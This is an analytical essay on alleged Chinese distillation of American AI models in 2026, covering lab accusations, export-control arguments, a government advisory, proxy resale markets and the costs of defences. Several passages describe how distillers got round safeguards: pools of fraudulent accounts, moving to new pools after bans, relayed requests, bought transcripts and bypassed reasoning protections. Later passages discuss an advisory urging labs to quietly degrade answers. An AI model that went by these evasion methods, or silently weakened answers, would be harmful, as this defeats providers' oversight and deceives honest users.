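Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that American labs add. Anthropic says distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" and so could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but it reports no test of a distilled model.

The way distillation works partly supports the claim. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a distiller collecting answers about programming will find few of them and has good reason to discard those. But Claude's refusals also limit what a distiller can take, because the student can't copy an explanation of how to make a pathogen if Claude won't give one. The student can still acquire general skill at reasoning or coding, which somebody might later use to cause harm.

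A bigger difficulty is that a Chinese lab chooses its models' safeguards whether or not it distils. It could train refusals into a distilled model or leave them out of one it developed itself. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was using Claude to write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek evidently knew how to add restrictions when it wanted them. Distillation adds to the danger mainly by making an unprotected model more capable, so the size of the danger depends on how much capability it adds.

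### The argument about chips

The same unknown matters for Anthropic's second argument, about American export controls on advanced chips. Critics say rapid Chinese progress proves that the controls don't work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both ordinary training and distillation.

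The point about chips is weaker than it sounds. Claude's answers come from computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, and CNAS says this helps Chinese labs by freeing their own scarce chips for other work. The labs still need chips to train on the answers, but Toner puts the datasets for leading models at several trillion words, and training on even 400 billion tokens takes only a fraction of the computing that such a dataset needs. Reinforcement learning on tasks that Claude has written would take more. If distillation lets a lab manage with fewer chips, it partly gets around chip controls, and the obvious response is to make American models harder to reach. CNAS wants that too, but still favours strict chip controls because a lab needs computing power to turn distilled data into better models and to run them for customers. That is a reasonable case for the controls, but it would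 be nearly as strong without distillation.

Anthropic's argument is also hard to disprove, because Anthropic can take Chinese labs falling behind as evidence that the controls work, and their keeping up as evidence that they are distilling and the controls are needed even more. Testing the argument would require measuring how much of the labs' progress came from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper measurement would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Comparing finished models doesn't help much, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, and this may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese labs have concentrated on them.

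In her April 2026 testimony, Toner accepted that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation but doubted that it was the main reason Chinese labs kept up. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including Chinese researchers' inventiveness and more traditional theft. A hacker had accessed OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury had convicted a former Google employee of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner warned that policies aimed only at distillation could make American products harder to use and divert attention from such cases. She wanted the Justice Department to tell AI companies that they could share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law, because their lawyers were advising them to limit such sharing.

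Toner's estimate fits the public evidence better than the opposing view, though there is some evidence for the latter. CNAS argues that if distillation were not paying off, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies to invest in it in such a competitive market. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But a lab will pay for answers whenever they are worth more than they cost, even if they are not the main source of its progress.

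There were also other possible explanations for DeepSeek's success. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* notes that DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 using 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a few months in 2023. Records obtained by the House China committee show that Nvidia's engineers also helped DeepSeek improve R1. Supporters of chip controls could use these facts to argue their case without mentioning distillation.

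### The timing

At the end of 2025 President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which the Taipei Times describes as about 18 months behind the best. OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations within about two months of that move. The timing raises the suspicion that they wanted to influence the argument over chips, especially in Anthropic's case, since its post included a section on export controls. A commentary from Fudan University makes the broader charge that the United States has used distillation to align its political agenda at home. A Chinese university has its own reasons to say so, but Congress and the White House were both acting on distillation by late April.

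There are other explanations for the timing. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek would soon release a major new model, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to speak when it did. OpenAI had also started raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, almost a year before the decision on the H200. Lobbying may well have affected when the two companies spoke and how much they said about China, but it doesn't explain Google's report, in which Google described similar attempts on Gemini without asking Washington for anything.

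## Larger campaigns and tighter access since April 2026

The White House took up the labs' complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, released a memo on distillation. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns against American models, but Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. According to ASIS International, he promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that distillers can't reproduce an American model's full abilities and end up selling similar models for less. That describes lost sales more than a military threat, though Kratsios also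 repeated the labs' warning about stripped safeguards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further the day before, backing a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing in May (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

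### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That was nearly twice as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed in February to three labs combined.

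Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, quotes parts of the letter. Anthropic called the campaign "brazen" for coming so soon after the White House had promised to act, but by Anthropic's own dates the campaign began the day before the memo. Anthropic also asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" and pointed out that Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange and so answers to American regulators. In February it had mostly argued for chip controls, but now it wanted a particular company punished. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, and asked what the fight meant for an Anthropic share offering. Investors could read the letter as an admission that a rival with enough false accounts can copy what Anthropic sells.

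Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, and American technology shares fell. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that later that month the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 with improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model, and threatened sanctions.

### The September figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all three months.

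| Lab | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The labs' totals aren't directly comparable because they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast as Moonshot during the two weeks that Anthropic measured.

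The two Alibaba counts also cannot be added together, because both include 1 May to 5 June. Subtracting one from the other leaves at least 122 million exchanges that the June letter did not count. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced to Alibaba a lot of traffic it had missed. Both possibilities reflect poorly on Anthropic's defences. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 850 each, while the accounts in the February disclosure had averaged under 700 each in total. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the traffic between labs must involve some judgement.

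Alibaba also used Claude to build infrastructure for developing its models and to research their design, and Zhipu used Claude to filter its training data. These uses were not distillation in the strict sense.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts and showed customers Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. Both kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of Xiaomi's was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect the sessions.

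The relayed requests included working passwords for a Russian government database, and camera footage of one person's movements in Chengdu that a user wanted analysed. If Anthropic's account is right, the labs wronged their own customers, whether or not distillation itself is wrong. The account also gives those customers a reason to avoid cheap Chinese models, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in publishing it at length. The relaying also changes what the totals measure, because Moonshot may have used a relayed request to serve a customer as well as to collect a training example.

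### The joint advisory and its list of models

The fullest government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September. These US intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and added xAI's model Grok to the list of targets. Anthropic's list of seven labs omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

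The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, a much stronger claim than Toner made to the Senate in April. They also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state direction.

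The advisory gives long lists of models, but its list for DeepSeek conflicts with the release dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and at least eight of the twelve came out later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so those three don't fit even the agencies' own period. The later models could at most have been used for the updates that DeepSeek released under the R1 and V3 names during 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one or two smaller variants on the list were available in time to train the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington.

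Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence, so distilling that model may not have broken any rule. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. In its own account of Moonshot, published within days, Anthropic describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable.

The agencies argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But that data was cheap to buy, since OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output in late 2024, and ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000 at that price. The agencies may have meant what the American labs spent to build the teacher models, but DeepSeek did not have to pay for that.

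The campaigns may still have happened. The agencies may hold good evidence that they can't publish, and their account of MiniMax is more specific. They report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which supports the suspicion that part of its traffic in February was ordinary programming. But the lists look hastily compiled and are a poor basis for the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI.

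### The replies from China

Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026) also got no answer from Alibaba for their article in the state-run *Global Times*, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation three months later.

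The Chinese government has replied more fully than the companies. After the April memo, its Foreign Ministry called the American claims groundless. When the White House accused Moonshot in July, the Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In the same statement, the ministry argued that distillation is common in both countries, which is consistent with the denial but makes it harder to believe.

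The Commerce Ministry responded to the September advisory by accusing the agencies of smearing a neutral technique and applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. O'Brien describes a related case in which the American maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged building its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. Moonshot publishes that model for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid what they accuse Moonshot of doing, which weakens the comparison. Now Finance (2026) reported from Hong Kong that the Foreign Ministry had accused Anthropic of distorting the facts in its September report. None of these replies addresses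 the account counts or the relayed requests.

### The market for resold access

The proxy services behind these campaigns, known as transfer stations, have many other customers. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity policy newsletter, describes the trade, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian. American labs don't sell to mainland China, so a chain of small businesses sells access to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists there. Some register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or a way to pay in local currency.

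Transfer stations may charge Chinese customers 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. They do this by using up free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people, and sometimes sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Anthropic says they also use stolen credit cards and API keys. The transfer stations also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese labs as training data.

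Of these sources of income, the sale of transcripts matters most for distillation. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A lab that buys transcripts never has to query Claude itself. The requests come from real users doing their own work, so Anthropic has no campaign of repetitive prompts to detect.

Uren argues that this market will outlast enforcement because there is too much money in it, distillers are only some of its customers, and traders will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. He thinks penalties for particular companies would be a better deterrent but doubts that the US government will risk its relations with China to impose them. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. The government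 held back to avoid raising tensions.

Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts and another case in Anthropic's report both support Uren's argument. In the other case, Anthropic shut down a service that resold Claude to biologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate, and the operator was back within days. But enforcement can help a lab without closing the market, because a distiller gets fewer exchanges for its money if accounts become scarcer and resold access becomes more expensive. Uren doesn't estimate how far prices would have to rise before distillation stopped being worthwhile, but with discounts of 70 percent or more, they would have to rise a lot.

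### What the defences cost honest customers

Anthropic now uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic into ordinary and suspicious, to look for extraction attempts, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. These measures also hurt customers whose honest work looks similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, concedes that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses, such as asking a model to explain its reasoning or grade another model's answers. A university group that scores 50,000 student essays with Claude would look much like a distiller. Chan compared telling the two apart to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought the labs could do better by sharing information.

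Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Honest customers must then hand over their documents, and Anthropic bans those who fail the check. The checks make each false account more expensive, but the professional resellers they are meant to stop are also the best prepared to pass them. These resellers forge documents or, Uren reports, travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person.

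Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, so customers no longer see the kind of detail that OpenAI's and Google's users had complained about losing.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added "preserved thinking" for new API accounts. A developer's software normally resends the earlier messages in a conversation with each new request, so the developer can edit them first. Preserved thinking stops new accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of Claude's encrypted reasoning. Honest developers also make such changes, for instance to save money by cutting old messages from a long task, or to give the model a new tool partway through. Older accounts are exempt, which probably makes them more valuable to resellers. Anthropic acknowledges that some labs bypassed certain protections for hidden reasoning, and says it is strengthening them.

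The most controversial defence is to give suspected distillers answers that are less useful for training. Google had said in February that it could degrade the performance of student models, and the September advisory recommends that all American labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, stresses that the labs are to do this without telling the user. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as less depth of reasoning, a different but still correct route to the answer, or variations in style. Shallower reasoning would give a customer a worse product at full price, while a different route to an equally correct solution would do little harm.

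The agencies want labs to keep the change secret because a distiller who knew of it would switch accounts. They say labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but they make no such exception for ordinary businesses. A business that Anthropic blocks by mistake will notice at once and can complain, but one that a lab quietly gives weaker answers may conclude that the model isn't very good. Distillers are better placed to notice, because Chinese companies, according to the advisory, run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Anthropic's September report does not include altered answers among the company's defences.

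### Dangerous skills from harmless data

When Anthropic warned in February that distillation spreads dangerous abilities, it reported no test of the claim. In September it wrote that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which the student model acquires and can apply to subjects outside its training data. Anthropic also says that distillation brought significant gains in areas such as coding with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

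It published no data and did not say which models it used, how many exchanges it trained on, how it measured danger, or how large the gain was. It also did not describe a comparison with a student model trained to reason equally well another way. Without that comparison, the result may show only that more capable models are more dangerous, including Chinese models that have never seen Claude's answers. The finding is still plausible, since better general reasoning ought to help with biology as it does with programming.

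The finding is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, which sells access to such reasoning. Anthropic limits what Fable will do in cybersecurity and says this worked against Zhipu. By its account, Zhipu's staff gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models weaker. But if ordinary exchanges can pass on dangerous abilities, refusing to discuss hacking protects much less than it appeared to in Zhipu's case.

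A lab could respond by selling its strongest models only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, and says it has seen no attempts to distil that model. It still sells Fable and Opus to the public, and OpenAI and Google sell strong models too. If only one lab withdrew its strongest models from public sale, it would lose customers to the others, and distillers would switch to the other labs' models. Earlier in 2026, temporary American export controls took Fable 5 off the market. Uren thinks they probably prevented Chinese distillation of it, but only by keeping everyone else from using it. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that it would restore access.
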